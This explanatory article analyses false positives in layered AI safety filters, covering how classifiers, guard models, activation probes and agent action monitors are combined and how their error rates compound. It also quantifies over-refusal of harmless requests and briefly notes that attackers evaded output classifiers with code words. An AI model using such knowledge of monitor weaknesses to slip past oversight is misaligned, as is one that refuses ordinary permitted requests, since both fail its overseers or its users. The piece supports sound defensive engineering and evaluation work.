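# False positives in layered safety filters and who bears them

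## What layered safety filters are and how their errors are counted

A safety filter is an automated check that can stop, change or reroute a message because it might do harm. Companies that run chatbots and online platforms rarely rely on just one. A question typed into a chatbot may pass through five or six before the user has a full answer, and usually any one of them can stop the exchange. Each filter is a layer, and the layers that a request and its answer pass through in one deployment form a stack. Layers let some harmful requests through and flag some harmless ones. A false positive is a flag on content that the deployer's own policy means to allow. Averages can hide who receives false positives, because a stack may stop very few harmless requests overall but still stop a good many from speakers of one dialect or from toxicologists.

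### One message through the stack

Someone whose mother is coughing after mixing two bathroom cleaners might ask which gas this is and how dangerous it might be. The request is harmless, though it is about toxic gas.

Developers begin filtering before they train a model, by removing material from its training text. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, describes a pipeline that filters training data partly to reduce personal information. Some developers remove whole documents, while others remove single tokens, the word fragments that models process. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research from January 2026, reports that removing tokens works better. False positives at this stage don't appear in logs of refusals. If a filter removed toxicology pages along with weapons recipes, the person with the coughing mother gets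 a vaguer answer rather than a refusal.

The first live layer is usually an input classifier, a program that sorts incoming messages into classes. In Astra's stack it is a fast topical classifier, which labels only whether content concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. It would probably flag the question about cleaners, and rightly, since the topic is chemical. The flag only sends the conversation to a guard model, a language model trained to label requests or answers as safe or unsafe, which classifies the answer using a written taxonomy of threats and blocks it if it is high-risk. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* explains that guard models of this kind are too slow and costly to run on everything, so smaller classifiers select what they check. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) lists cruder tools that are still used alongside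 these models, namely blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files.

The model that writes the answer is also a layer, because developers train it to decline some requests. It reads the whole conversation and, unlike a plain block, can answer the safe part of a request and leave out the rest. When it declines a harmless request outright, the user gets a false refusal, just as if a filter had blocked the request. On OpenAI's biology prompts, Astra responded safely to 99.8% of the severe ones, compared with 94.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of benign prompts that it did not over-refuse fell from 98.9% to 97.8%, which OpenAI calls a slight regression. False refusals on that test therefore doubled, from 1.1% to 2.2%.

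While the model composes its answer, a probe may read its activations, the numbers that the model computes internally at every token. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, put the computation this takes for one mid-sized open model at about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with some 8 billion for running a small separate classifier. But a probe works only with the model whose activations it was trained on. The one in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) also applies a single fixed policy, learned from labels supplied by an AI judge. In Astra's stack, a suspicious pattern makes the system pause the text on the user's screen while a separate check runs. If that check finds no harm, the text resumes, so a false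 alarm at this stage delays the answer.

An output classifier reads the model's answer. Older versions read only the answer, so attackers could evade them by getting the model to use code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemical reagents. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and then evaluates the growing answer in that context. Checking an answer as it streams is a particular risk for harmless users because a single flag cuts off the rest of the answer, and a long answer has many points where a stray high score can occur. To reduce this risk, the team averaged their probe's scores over 16 tokens during training.

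The last layer uses the account's history. OpenAI may respond to a worrying pattern with extra monitoring, a more restrictive configuration, suspension or a ban, and concedes that account-level enforcement is "a coarse tool". For accounts assessed as higher risk, the model also refuses more dual-use requests, meaning those with both good and bad applications. False positives can therefore plausibly lead to more false positives. If a toxicologist's ordinary questions are flagged often enough, the account may be put under stricter limits, and more of those questions will then be refused.

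Safety filters can affect a user's request in several ways. The help pages of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describe blocks before the answer starts, blocks midstream, and fallback, which sends the flagged request to a less capable model. To disrupt coordinated attacks, Anthropic also charges for certain requests that its classifiers stop before any output, in the categories where it says its false-positive rates are lowest. Agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools, face a further monitor that looks for unauthorised actions by the model itself. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that the company's checks may interrupt legitimate work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

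### Why deployers stack them

Developers layer safety filters because people keep finding jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to give help it was trained to refuse, and no known layer stops all of them. *GPT-5.6 The System Card* quotes OpenAI as writing that "no single safeguard is sufficient against determined or adaptive misuse." Astra's own refusals stopped 91.5% of a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for Sol, but that still leaves about one in twelve for other layers to catch. Anthropic's first classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, according to the company's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

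Layers help most when they make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of a probe and a separate classifier agreed less than the scores of two separate classifiers, and that the probe-classifier pair stopped more attacks. OpenAI trains its model's biology refusals apart from its classifiers "to decorrelate our safeguards". It also expects that someone trying to make a biological weapon would need tailored help at many steps, so a stack that interrupts often is useful even if each layer misses some harmful requests. Layers that use little compute can also handle most of the traffic, which makes it practical to run more compute-intensive layers on the rest.

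This argument is almost impossible to rebut where one successful attempt could kill thousands of people, but it gets weaker as the harm gets milder. With rude language, for example, a miss may do no more harm than a false alarm, so a deployer who copies the architecture of a bioweapons filter also copies a level of caution that may not be justified.

### Scores, thresholds and the two errors

Most layers turn a text into a score, often between 0 and 1, and flag it if the score is at or above a threshold. (The model's trained refusal is the exception. It has no dial; changing it takes training or new instructions.) Kuamr, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, write the two possible errors as conditional probabilities. In plain words:

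- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that a layer flags.
- The miss rate is the share of harmful items that it does not flag. Recall is one minus the miss rate.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that really are harmful.

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that a filter flags, while precision is the share of flagged items that are actually harmful. Because the denominators differ, a filter can do very well on one measure and very badly on the other. The table below uses invented numbers for a filter tested on 1,000 harmless and 100 harmful texts.

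| Threshold | Harmless texts flagged | Harmful texts missed | Precision on the test set | Precision in traffic with 100 harmful requests per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 80 (8%) | 2 (2%) | 55% | 0.12% |
| 0.5 | 10 (1%) | 5 (5%) | 90% | 0.94% |
| 0.8 | 1 (0.1%) | 30 (30%) | 99% | 6.5% |

Raising the threshold flags fewer harmless texts but misses more harmful ones, and lowering it does the reverse. Kumar and colleagues, who work for a company that sells such filters, hypothesise that any reduction in missed harm must make the system worse for users in some way. That is roughly true of a fixed filter, but developers do build better filters, which can reduce both errors at once.

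They don't always do better on both measures, though. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, tested Astra with its safeguards on and found that it refused 82.9% of the requests it was supposed to refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol. But the share of benign requests it allowed fell from 99% to 95.3%, so it blocked nearly five times as many of them as Sol did.

Choosing the threshold means deciding how much each kind of error matters relative to the other. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) set the threshold for Google's cyber-misuse probes to minimise a weighted sum of the error rates, with false positives on ordinary, unrelated traffic weighted most heavily. Cunningham and colleagues instead set several of their classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and then measured how many attacks got through.

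### When harm is rare

The last column of the table deserves a slower look, because it surprises nearly everyone. Take the middle row, with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, and put that filter in front of a million requests of which 100 are harmful. It catches 95 of the 100. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900, which is 9,999 harmless requests. Of 10,094 flags, 95 are right, or 0.94%. The filter is the same one that had 90% precision on the test set; only the mix of traffic has changed. With *p* for the harmful share of traffic, *r* for recall and *f* for the false-positive rate,

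$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\,r}{p\,r + (1-p)\,f}$$

For even half the flags to be right at this base rate, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500.

Whether low precision matters depends on what a flag triggers. A quick second check on 9,999 false alarms takes only a modest amount of computing, but if each false alarm puts a warning on an account, each one gives a user reason to complain.

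When almost all traffic is harmless, the share of all requests that a stack refuses is nearly the same as its false-positive rate, so deployers can report the former without labelling any requests. Cunningham and colleagues reported that their final system would have refused 0.05% of a month's production queries. Anthropic's summary of the work calls this the refusal rate "on harmless queries", which is a fair approximation, though nobody had sorted the queries. Comparisons with earlier systems need more care. The usual baseline is the first-generation system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of the 5,000 conversations tested. But when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt a system of the older design and set its thresholds themselves, it refused only 0.073% of production traffic, so much of the drop from the 2025 figure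 seems to come from something other than the new architecture.

### Mistakes and margins

These rates are meaningful only once someone has defined what the filter should stop. Whether a flag on the bathroom-cleaner question is an error depends on the deployer's policy, which can change. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* reports that new OpenAI models often launch under stricter policies, which the company later adjusts. Blocking the same question can therefore be correct one month and a false positive the next.

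Deployers also block content they believe is harmless. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use, and benign. It expects to allow many low-risk dual-use requests, but blocks a large fraction of them so that fewer dangerous requests get through. The safety margin is this very likely harmless content that Anthropic blocks on purpose. Anthropic can widen or narrow the margin, and it chose a wider one for its Fable 5 model than before.

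Better training data can fix a classifier's mistakes, but only a decision by the deployer can shrink a safety margin. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defines false positives as flags on out-of-scope content, but a few paragraphs later applies the term to requests inside the margin. For the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic keeps the two apart. A deployer who counts refusals inside the margin as policy rather than error can report a lower false-positive rate without answering any more requests. The user gets the same refusal either way, so an honest account needs to report both the classifier's mistakes and the refusals due to the margin.

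### Two ways to combine layers

Under the any-flag rule, the stack blocks a request if at least one layer flags it. Under the confirmation rule, it blocks a request only if a second layer also flags it. Suppose two layers each flag 10 of 1,000 harmless requests and each miss 5 of 100 harmful ones. With the any-flag rule, the pair blocks between 10 and 20 harmless requests, depending on how much the flags overlap, and misses at most 5 harmful ones. With confirmation, it blocks at most 10 harmless requests and misses between 5 and 10 harmful ones. The any-flag rule therefore catches more harmful requests than confirmation but produces more false positives, which accumulate as layers are added.

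Real stacks mix the two. In Astra's, a flag from any topical classifier escalates a conversation, but the guard model has to confirm before anything is blocked. Kramár and colleagues pass requests with very low probe scores, block those with very high ones, and consult a language model only for scores in between. An escalated exchange can still get its answer, so the early layer can be set to over-flag. In Cunningham and colleagues' system, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the stack refused 0.05%, so roughly 109 of every 110 escalated exchanges went through. Confirmation doesn't cover the model's own refusals, however, so the model can still refuse a harmless request that every monitor has cleared.

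## Calculating the false-positive rate of a whole stack

To find out how many harmless requests an any-flag stack blocks, count the ones that get through. If the first layer flags a share $f_1$ of harmless requests, it lets through $1-f_1$. If the second layer then flags the survivors at its usual rate $f_2$, the share that passes both is $(1-f_1)(1-f_2)$, and each further layer multiplies the result by one more factor. The stack blocks the rest, so for $n$ layers its false-positive rate is

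$$F = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-f_i)$$

where ∏ means "multiply together". Five layers that each flag 1% of harmless requests let through $0.99^5$, or 95.1%, and block 4.9%. Five layers at 10% block 41%.

| Number of layers | 0.1% each | 1% each | 2% each | 10% each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20% | 1.99% | 3.96% | 19% |
| 5 | 0.50% | 4.90% | 9.61% | 41% |
| 10 | 1.00% | 9.56% | 18.3% | 65% |

When the layers' false-positive rates are small, the stack's rate is almost their sum, so one bad layer can account for most of it. For example, five layers with rates of 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1% and 3% together block 4.7% of harmless requests. Removing the worst layer lowers that to 1.8%, while removing the best one lowers it by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

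A layer gets its own factor in the product only if it can block on its own. If a topical classifier only passes conversations to a guard model, the two share one factor, based on the rate at which both flag a benign conversation. Three layers of *CivicShield* (2026), a design for government chatbots, have estimated false-positive rates of 3.5%, 1% and 2.5%, which would compound to 6.9% if each could block. But a flag from one of these layers only raises a running risk score, and the calculation assumes that 30% of flags end in a block, which lowers the combined rate to 2.1%. Both the 30% and the layer rates are estimates rather than measurements, so a deployer should treat 2.1% as a target.

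### Five guards of "90% accuracy"

Engineers also repeat the table's 41% as a claim about accuracy, but that claim is wrong. Bhavsar's *Implementing AI Guardrails*, a guide on the software company Splunk's website, warns that five chained guards, each 90% accurate, block 41% of legitimate traffic. Prem AI's *Production LLM Guardrails* gives the arithmetic ($0.9^5 = 0.59$, leaving 0.41), and Confident AI's *LLM Guardrails for Data Leakage, Prompt Injection, and More* rounds the result to 40%.

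The multiplication is fine, but accuracy is the wrong number to multiply. Accuracy is the share of all test items, harmful and harmless together, that a filter labels correctly. If $\pi$ is the harmful share of the test set, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false-positive rate, then

$$\text{accuracy} = \pi r + (1-\pi)(1-f)$$

On a test set that is half harmful, very different filters all come out at 90%:

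| Recall | False-positive rate | Accuracy | Harmless requests that five such layers block, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| 81% | 1% | 90% | 4.9% |
| 90% | 10% | 90% | 41% |
| 100% | 20% | 90% | 67% |

So "90% accuracy" is compatible with a stack that blocks no harmless requests and with one that blocks two in three. The claim is nearly right if the accuracy figure comes from live traffic, where almost every request is harmless and accuracy is close to $1-f$. But accuracy is a useless measure there, because if 100 requests per million are harmful, a filter that never flags anything is 99.99% accurate. A buyer should ask the vendor for the false-positive rate on harmless text that resembles the buyer's own traffic.

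The 41% figure also depends on the layers' errors being independent. Without that assumption, five layers that each block 10% of harmless requests could together block anywhere from 10% to 50% of them.

Bhavsar advises keeping the cumulative rate below 2%, which allows five equal, independent layers about 0.4% each. The guide recommends getting there with a cascade that runs the checks needing the least computing first and the more demanding ones only on requests that pass. This saves computing time but can't reduce false positives, because a request that any check would flag is still blocked. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* (Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou, 2025) derives error rates for combined medical tests that are the same whether a clinic runs the tests side by side or one after another. A cascade lowers the false-positive rate only if a later layer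 can overturn an earlier flag.

### When layers flag the same requests

The product formula assumes that layers are independent, meaning that a harmless request that trips one layer is no more likely than any other harmless request to trip the second. This is unlikely to be true of safety filters. The question about bathroom cleaners and toxic gas could trip a keyword list, a guard model and the answering model, all for the same reason. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) uses the formula to model an insurer's assistant and, with rates chosen for illustration, calculates that just an input filter and an output filter would block 4.9% of legitimate requests. It then gives cases where independence fails, such as layers from the same model family being fooled together and layers that can't parse a language all missing attacks written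 in it. These cases concern missed attacks, but the same causes would plausibly produce shared false alarms.

Some limits hold however the layers overlap:

$$\max_i f_i \;\le\; F \;\le\; \min\Big(1, \sum_i f_i\Big)$$

If five layers each flag 10 of 1,000 harmless requests, the stack blocks between 10 and 50 of them. It blocks 10 (1%) when all five layers flag the same requests and 50 (5%) when no two layers flag the same one. Statisticians call these limits the Boole–Fréchet bounds, and Böttcher and colleagues note that they are the tightest available to someone who knows only the individual rates.

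Assuming independence, the answer for those five layers was 49 requests, almost the maximum. At low rates, the product formula is therefore close to a worst case, and a stack whose layers overlap will block fewer harmless requests than the formula predicts. This holds as long as the layers check the same text. If one layer rewrites the prompt for the next, the stack can refuse requests that no layer refuses on its own. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) found this in a stack of seven safeguards.

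For two layers, a single extra number is enough to place the stack between the bounds. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the two layers' flags on harmless requests, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always agree. The share of harmless requests that both layers flag is

$$f_{12} = f_1 f_2 + \rho\sqrt{f_1(1-f_1)\,f_2(1-f_2)}$$

and the any-flag rate is the sum of the two rates minus this overlap, which the sum has counted twice:

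$$F = f_1 + f_2 - f_{12}$$

If two layers each have a 2% false-positive rate and are independent, their overlap is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%, and the stack blocks 4% − 0.04% = 3.96% of benign requests. At $\rho = 0.5$, the square root is 0.0196, so the overlap grows to 0.0004 + 0.5 × 0.0196 = 0.0102, or 1.02%, and the stack blocks 2.98%.

A correlation of 0.5 is strong, since a harmless request that trips the first layer then has a 51% chance of tripping the second, instead of 2%. An engineer also can't infer much about one pair of layers from a value of $\rho$ measured on another because, as Alotaibi and Ahmed point out, two yes-or-no indicators can reach a correlation of 1 only if their rates match. For layers at 1% and 5%, the correlation can't go above 0.44, and at that value the second layer already flags everything the first does.

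In practice, it is often easier to count the overlap directly. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of a disease in sheep, uses a covariance in place of the $\rho$ term in the formula above. That covariance is the observed overlap minus $f_1 f_2$. Another option is to measure each layer only on the harmless requests that reach it. The product formula is then exact, without assuming independence. In the example at $\rho = 0.5$, the second layer flags only 1% of the harmless requests that the first lets through, and 1 − 0.98 × 0.99 is again 2.98%. A conditional rate applies only to one order of layers and one setting of the earlier thresholds, so it must be measured again whenever either changes.

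Medical data show how far off an estimate that assumes independent errors can be. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests performed in sequence*, looked at patients who took the same stool test for bowel cancer twice. The first test wrongly flagged 129 of 1,299 people without cancer. If a second test had the same error rate and erred independently, the any-flag rule would flag 18.9% of them. It actually flagged 13.6%, and the correlation between the two results was 0.479. The second round produced fewer false alarms (111), which explains part of the gap, but an estimate that uses each round's actual rate and assumes independence is still 17.6%. Repeating one test is an extreme kind of layering, so the errors of two filters with different designs may well overlap less.

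### What each rule buys

Deployers accept the extra false positives of the any-flag rule because it raises recall. A harmful request gets through only if every layer misses it, so for independent layers the stack's recall is $1 - \prod(1-r_i)$. For two independent layers under the confirmation rule, recall is $r_1 r_2$ and the false-positive rate is $f_1 f_2$. The table compares the rules for two layers that each catch 80% of harmful requests and flag 2% of harmless ones.

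| Rule | Correlation between layers | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer alone | – | 2% | 80% |
| Any-flag | 0 | 3.96% | 96% |
| Any-flag | 0.5 | 2.98% | 88% |
| Confirmation | 0 | 0.04% | 64% |
| Confirmation | 0.5 | 1.02% | 72% |

Adding the second, independent layer under the any-flag rule raises recall by 16 percentage points and the false-positive rate by about two. Because harmful requests are rare, the trade looks less favorable in counts than in percentages. In a million requests of which 100 are harmful, the second layer stops 16 more harmful requests and about 19,600 more harmless ones. Whether that is worth it depends on how much harm those 16 requests could have led to.

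Requiring confirmation reverses both effects. Böttcher and colleagues recommend confirming positives with tests run in series when the condition is rare and the aim is to save tests and make a positive result trustworthy. Some deployed designs tend towards this approach. In *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026), for instance, the later stages mostly clear false alarms from a rule engine.

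Correlation between filters is much more dangerous to a confirmation rule than to an any-flag rule. Assuming independence overstates false positives for the any-flag rule, here by about a third, but understates them for the confirmation rule. If an engineer multiplies 2% by 2% and promises a false-positive rate of 0.04%, but the correlation turns out to be 0.5, the actual rate will be 1.02%, or about 25 times as many wrongly blocked requests.

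A separate correlation, the one on harmful requests, determines how much recall a second layer adds. In the stool-test data, the equivalent correlation among patients with cancer was 0.667, higher than among the healthy patients. The repeat test found no cancer that the first had missed, and it added 48 false alarms. With only ten cancers in the sample, this is weak evidence about recall, as Fanshawe and colleagues stress, but it does show that a second layer can add false alarms without catching anything new. Böttcher and colleagues compared nine antibody tests in pairs and also found that, among the infected, two tests came up positive together 42% more often than independence would predict.

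Many rules fall between the two extremes, such as blocking a request when at least two of three layers flag it. With the rates above and independent layers, this rule would block 0.12% of harmless requests and catch 89.6% of harmful ones, which is better than a single layer on both measures. Three layers allow 256 possible rules, and Böttcher and colleagues wrote an algorithm that picks out the efficient ones. For three COVID-19 tests, one efficient rule gave a positive result if the first two tests were both positive or if the third was. It had a recall of 84.6% and a false-positive rate of 0.003%, against 97.5% and 1.3% for the any-flag rule. The 0.003% is probably too low, because the calculation assumes independence and the third test's false-positive rate had a median of zero in earlier studies. The same design can still be used for safety filters, with the most precise layer able to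 block alone and the noisier ones blocking only when they agree.

### From messages to people

If a stack blocks a share $q$ of a user's harmless messages, and its errors are independent from one message to the next, the chance of at least one block in $m$ harmless messages is $1-(1-q)^m$. At 0.5% per message, a user who sends 200 harmless messages has a 63% chance of at least one block. With five independent layers that each block 1% of harmless messages, the chance passes 50% at the fourteenth message.

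This calculation assumes that the filter flags harmless messages at random, but a classifier normally gives the same text the same score if its settings haven't changed. Its false-positive rate therefore depends on the mix of messages it receives. At a rate of 0.5%, one harmless message in 200 has features that trip the filter. Those features come from what people write about and how they write, which change little from day to day. For example, a toxicologist who asks about one poison on Monday will probably ask about another on Tuesday.

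Suppose 1,000 people each send 200 harmless messages and the stack blocks 1,000 of those messages, or 0.5%. Every user could face the same 0.5% risk, or the stack could block 10% of the messages from 50 people and none from anyone else.

| | Same risk for everyone | All blocks fall on 5% of users |
|---|---|---|
| Average false-positive rate | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Users with no blocks | 367 | 950 |
| Users with one or two blocks | 553 | 0 |
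| Users with three or more blocks | 80 | 50, with about 20 each |

In the first version, most users are slightly annoyed. In the second, 95% of users are never blocked, while the other 5% have one in ten messages blocked and would reasonably conclude that the product isn't meant for them.

The average is the same in these cases because it is a weighted mean. If group $k$ sends a share $w_k$ of the harmless messages and has a false-positive rate $q_k$, the average is $\sum_k w_k q_k$. In the second version that is 0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 0%, or 0.5%. A small group can have a very high rate without raising the average much. The people who see the average are likely to test the product with messages like their own, and if they belong to the group that sends the other 95% of messages, they will find nothing wrong.

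The share of users who have had at least one block is a misleading measure. For any fixed average risk and equal numbers of messages, the share falls as the risk becomes more uneven, because more of the blocks are repeats on the same people. It is 63% in the first version and 5% in the second. A deployer who tracked this share could record a large success while 50 people were losing a tenth of their messages.

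The number of blocks per person is more revealing. If everyone had the same 0.5% risk of a false block on each message, the chance of ten or more false blocks in 200 messages would be about one in ten million. Even a handful of users with that many blocks, all on messages confirmed to be harmless, is strong evidence that the errors cluster.

Real splits are usually less extreme than 10% and zero. If the stack blocked 5% of messages from the unlucky 50 users and 0.26% of everyone else's, the average would still be 0.5%. The unlucky users would have about ten blocks each, but about 41% of the other users would have at least one. Complaints would therefore come from both groups, and the unlucky users would be hard to identify from complaints alone.

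### Agents and repeated checks

False positives accumulate much faster with an agent, because one task can take hundreds of actions and a monitor may check each of them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for a coding agent that can read files and edit the user's project freely, while a classifier checks riskier actions such as shell commands and web requests. The classifier's first stage is a quick yes-or-no check, instructed to err on the side of blocking. On 10,000 real actions from sessions run by Anthropic's employees, it had a false-positive rate of 8.5%. A second stage reasons at more length about the flagged actions, and with both stages only 0.4% of harmless actions were blocked. This is an example of the confirmation rule, and recall fell as expected. The share of overeager actions (those that went beyond what the user had authorised) that the classifier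 missed rose from 6.6% to 17%, although the sample had only 52 of them.

If errors were independent, a task with a false-positive rate of 8.5% per checked action would reach a 50% chance of at least one false block after eight actions. At 0.4%, it would take 173 actions, and at 3.2%, the rate for a judge model in *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026), it would take 22. If 1% of the actions were attacks, only 22.7% of that judge's blocks would be correct. The paper therefore recommends sending the judge's flags to human review or automatic rollback instead of blocking silently.

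Anthropic deals with the problem by reducing the disruption from each error. When the system blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries another way, so a false positive usually causes only one retry. The system stops and prompts the user only after three denials in a row or 20 in total, and if no user is present, it ends the process.

How often harmless sessions hit that limit depends almost entirely on whether false denials cluster. If errors were independent at a rate of 0.4%, a run of three false denials would start about once in 16 million checked actions. But after a denial, the agent is still working on the same task and the classifier is still reading the same conversation, so one error may make another more likely. If a false denial raised the chance of another on the next action to 50%, while the overall rate stayed at 0.4%, a run of three would start about once in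 2,000 actions. The interrupted sessions would mostly belong to people whose ordinary work resembles something dangerous.

The 0.4% was also measured on Anthropic's own staff. New sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans have run in this mode by default since August 14, 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, so the classifier now checks the work of a far more varied group. When the rate was measured, the classifier by default trusted only the code repository the user was working in. People who work across several internal services will probably see more false denials than the average suggests, at least until they add those services to the trusted list.

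## What happens when assembled stacks are tested

The product formula predicts a stack's false-positive rate from the rates of its layers. Checking the prediction requires running the layers together, which Alotaibi and Ahmed did in August 2026 with seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open chat model from 2023. They tested each safeguard alone with the model, then all seven at once under the any-flag rule, and counted the false refusals.

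The harmless prompts came from two sets. The first has 100 prompts, each a harmless counterpart to a harmful prompt in the same benchmark. The second has 400 prompts sampled from OR-Bench, a public collection of harmless prompts that look risky enough to provoke refusals.

| Safeguard, tested alone with the model | What it does | Matched prompts | OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The model answers or declines by itself | 8% | 16% |
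| Likelihood filter | Blocks text to which the model assigns a very low probability | 8% | 16% |
| Token-anomaly statistic | Blocks text with unusual tokens | 8% | 16% |
| Early-layer probe | Scores activations from an early layer of the model | 15% | 17% |
| Perturbation aggregator | Sends the model four copies with 10% of characters changed and follows the majority | 20% | 31% |
| Middle-layer probe | Scores activations from the middle of the model | 26% | 25% |
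| Guard model | Classifies the prompt and the answer | 26% | 35% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | Adds an instruction that makes the model readier to refuse | 39% | 86% |

The next table gives the results for all seven together. The third row is a correction to the published estimate.

| All seven safeguards | Matched prompts | OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| At least one refused in the separate tests | 60% | 90% |
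| Product formula, as published | 81% | 97% |
| Product formula, counting the model's own refusals once | 68% | 92% |
| Assembled stack, measured | 83% | 99.5% |

### Two errors that cancel

On the matched prompts, the formula predicts a refusal rate of 81%, close to the stack's actual 83%, but only because two errors nearly cancel out. One raises the prediction by about 13 percentage points, and the other lowers it by about 15.

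The first error is double counting. Vicuna refused 8 of the 100 matched prompts with no safeguards at all. Because Alotaibi and Ahmed tested every safeguard with Vicuna behind it, those 8 refusals are part of all seven rates, and multiplying the rates counts them seven times. To count them once, take the model's own rate $f_0$ out of each factor and put it back a single time:

$$F = 1-(1-f_0)\prod_{i=1}^{7}\frac{1-f_i}{1-f_0}$$

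The bare model answers 92 of the 100 prompts. Of those 92, the priming prompt causes 31 to be refused, the guard model and the middle-layer probe 18 each, the aggregator 12, the early-layer probe 7, and the two remaining filters none. If these refusals were independent, about 32 prompts would get through and the stack would refuse 68. This assumes that the model still refuses its original 8 whichever safeguard is running. That should hold for filters that only pass or block, but it is less certain for the priming prompt and the aggregator, which change what the model reads.

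The correction weakens one of the paper's conclusions. Alotaibi and Ahmed infer that the safeguards refuse many of the same harmless prompts from the gap between the 60% in the separate tests and the 81% from the formula. Most of that gap comes from counting one model seven times. Correcting this lowers the formula's figure to 68%, and with only 100 prompts, the 95% interval around the 60% runs from 50% to 69%, which includes 68%. On OR-Bench, the gap shrinks to 90% against 92%. The safeguards may well share some false positives, but this experiment is weak evidence that they do.

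The second error matters more to anyone building a stack. The assembled stack refused all 60 prompts that at least one safeguard had refused alone, plus 23 that none had refused alone. On OR-Bench it refused 398 of 400 prompts, about 38 more than the separate tests would suggest. No formula based on the separate rates can predict these extra refusals.

These false positives arise because two of the safeguards change the model's input instead of only passing or blocking it. The priming prompt changes the model's instructions, and the aggregator replaces the user's prompt with four garbled copies. When the aggregator is tested alone, the garbled copies go to a model with its ordinary instructions. In the stack, they go to a model already primed to refuse, so the stack may block a harmless prompt that would get through either safeguard alone.

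Alotaibi and Ahmed add that the probes then read activations from an answer that the other layers have already altered. This seems inconsistent with their description of the stack, in which the probes run on the raw prompt before the model writes anything. The priming prompt and the aggregator seem to be the more likely causes. With the guard model removed, the six remaining safeguards still refused 82 of the 100 matched prompts, which supports this. The next step would be to test that pair alone, but the published false-refusal rates cover only single safeguards and the stacks of six and seven.

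All three runs gave the same figure, 23, but they used the same harmless prompts, so they amount to one result repeated three times.

If every layer in a stack only passes or blocks, an engineer can estimate the stack's false positives by running each layer separately on the same harmless prompts and counting the prompts that at least one layer refuses. Apart from some variation between runs, the whole stack would refuse the same number. If a layer edits the prompt, adds instructions or samples several answers, the count can be far too low, and the engineer has to run the whole stack to find out by how much.

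### Separating the filter's refusals from the model's

The double counting shows why a deployer needs to know how many refusals come from the answering model itself. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, describe a way to measure this without new data. When a guard model blocks a prompt, the system returns a fixed refusal text and never queries the answering model. Responses that exactly match this text are therefore the guard's refusals, and a second model can identify the answering model's refusals among the rest. On harmful prompts, the guard's share of all refusals ranged from 0% to 99% depending on how the team ran the test.

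This method counts the refusals each component issued, which can differ a good deal from the number that would disappear if the deployer removed the guard. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, the model alone refused 8 of the matched prompts. The middle-layer probe blocked 26, and the probe and model together also refused 26, so the probe must have blocked all 8 that the model refused. The probe issued every refusal, but removing it would let only 18 more prompts through. The early-layer probe blocked 7, and together with the model it refused 15, so its blocks didn't overlap with the model's refusals and removing it would let all 7 through.

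That lack of overlap is probably a sign of a poor harm detector rather than of useful diversity. The early-layer probe scored a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one only 64% of the time (a ranking quality of 0.643), when guessing would give 50%. It was much better at telling two harmless collections of text apart (0.866), so it seems largely to detect topics. Because such a layer responds to something other than harm, it adds false positives that no other layer has.

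Counting blocks also misses layers that never block. The priming prompt is one of these, although it raised refusals of matched prompts from 8% to 39%. Zhang and colleagues found even larger effects from SAGE, a defence that wraps the user's message in safety instructions. They gave five models 100 harmless prompts with and without it:

| Model | Refused without SAGE | Refused with SAGE |
|---|---|---|
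| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3% | 14% |
| GPT-4o mini | 4% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11% | 91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20% | 71% |

A log of blocks would record zero for SAGE in every row. The over-refusal that SAGE adds is visible only in comparison with the undefended model, and it ranges from 11 to 80 percentage points across models. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) reports similar variation for two other defences that add instructions, and concludes that over-refusal depends on the combination of defence and model. A deployer who changes models therefore can't assume that the old measurement still holds, even if every filter is unchanged.

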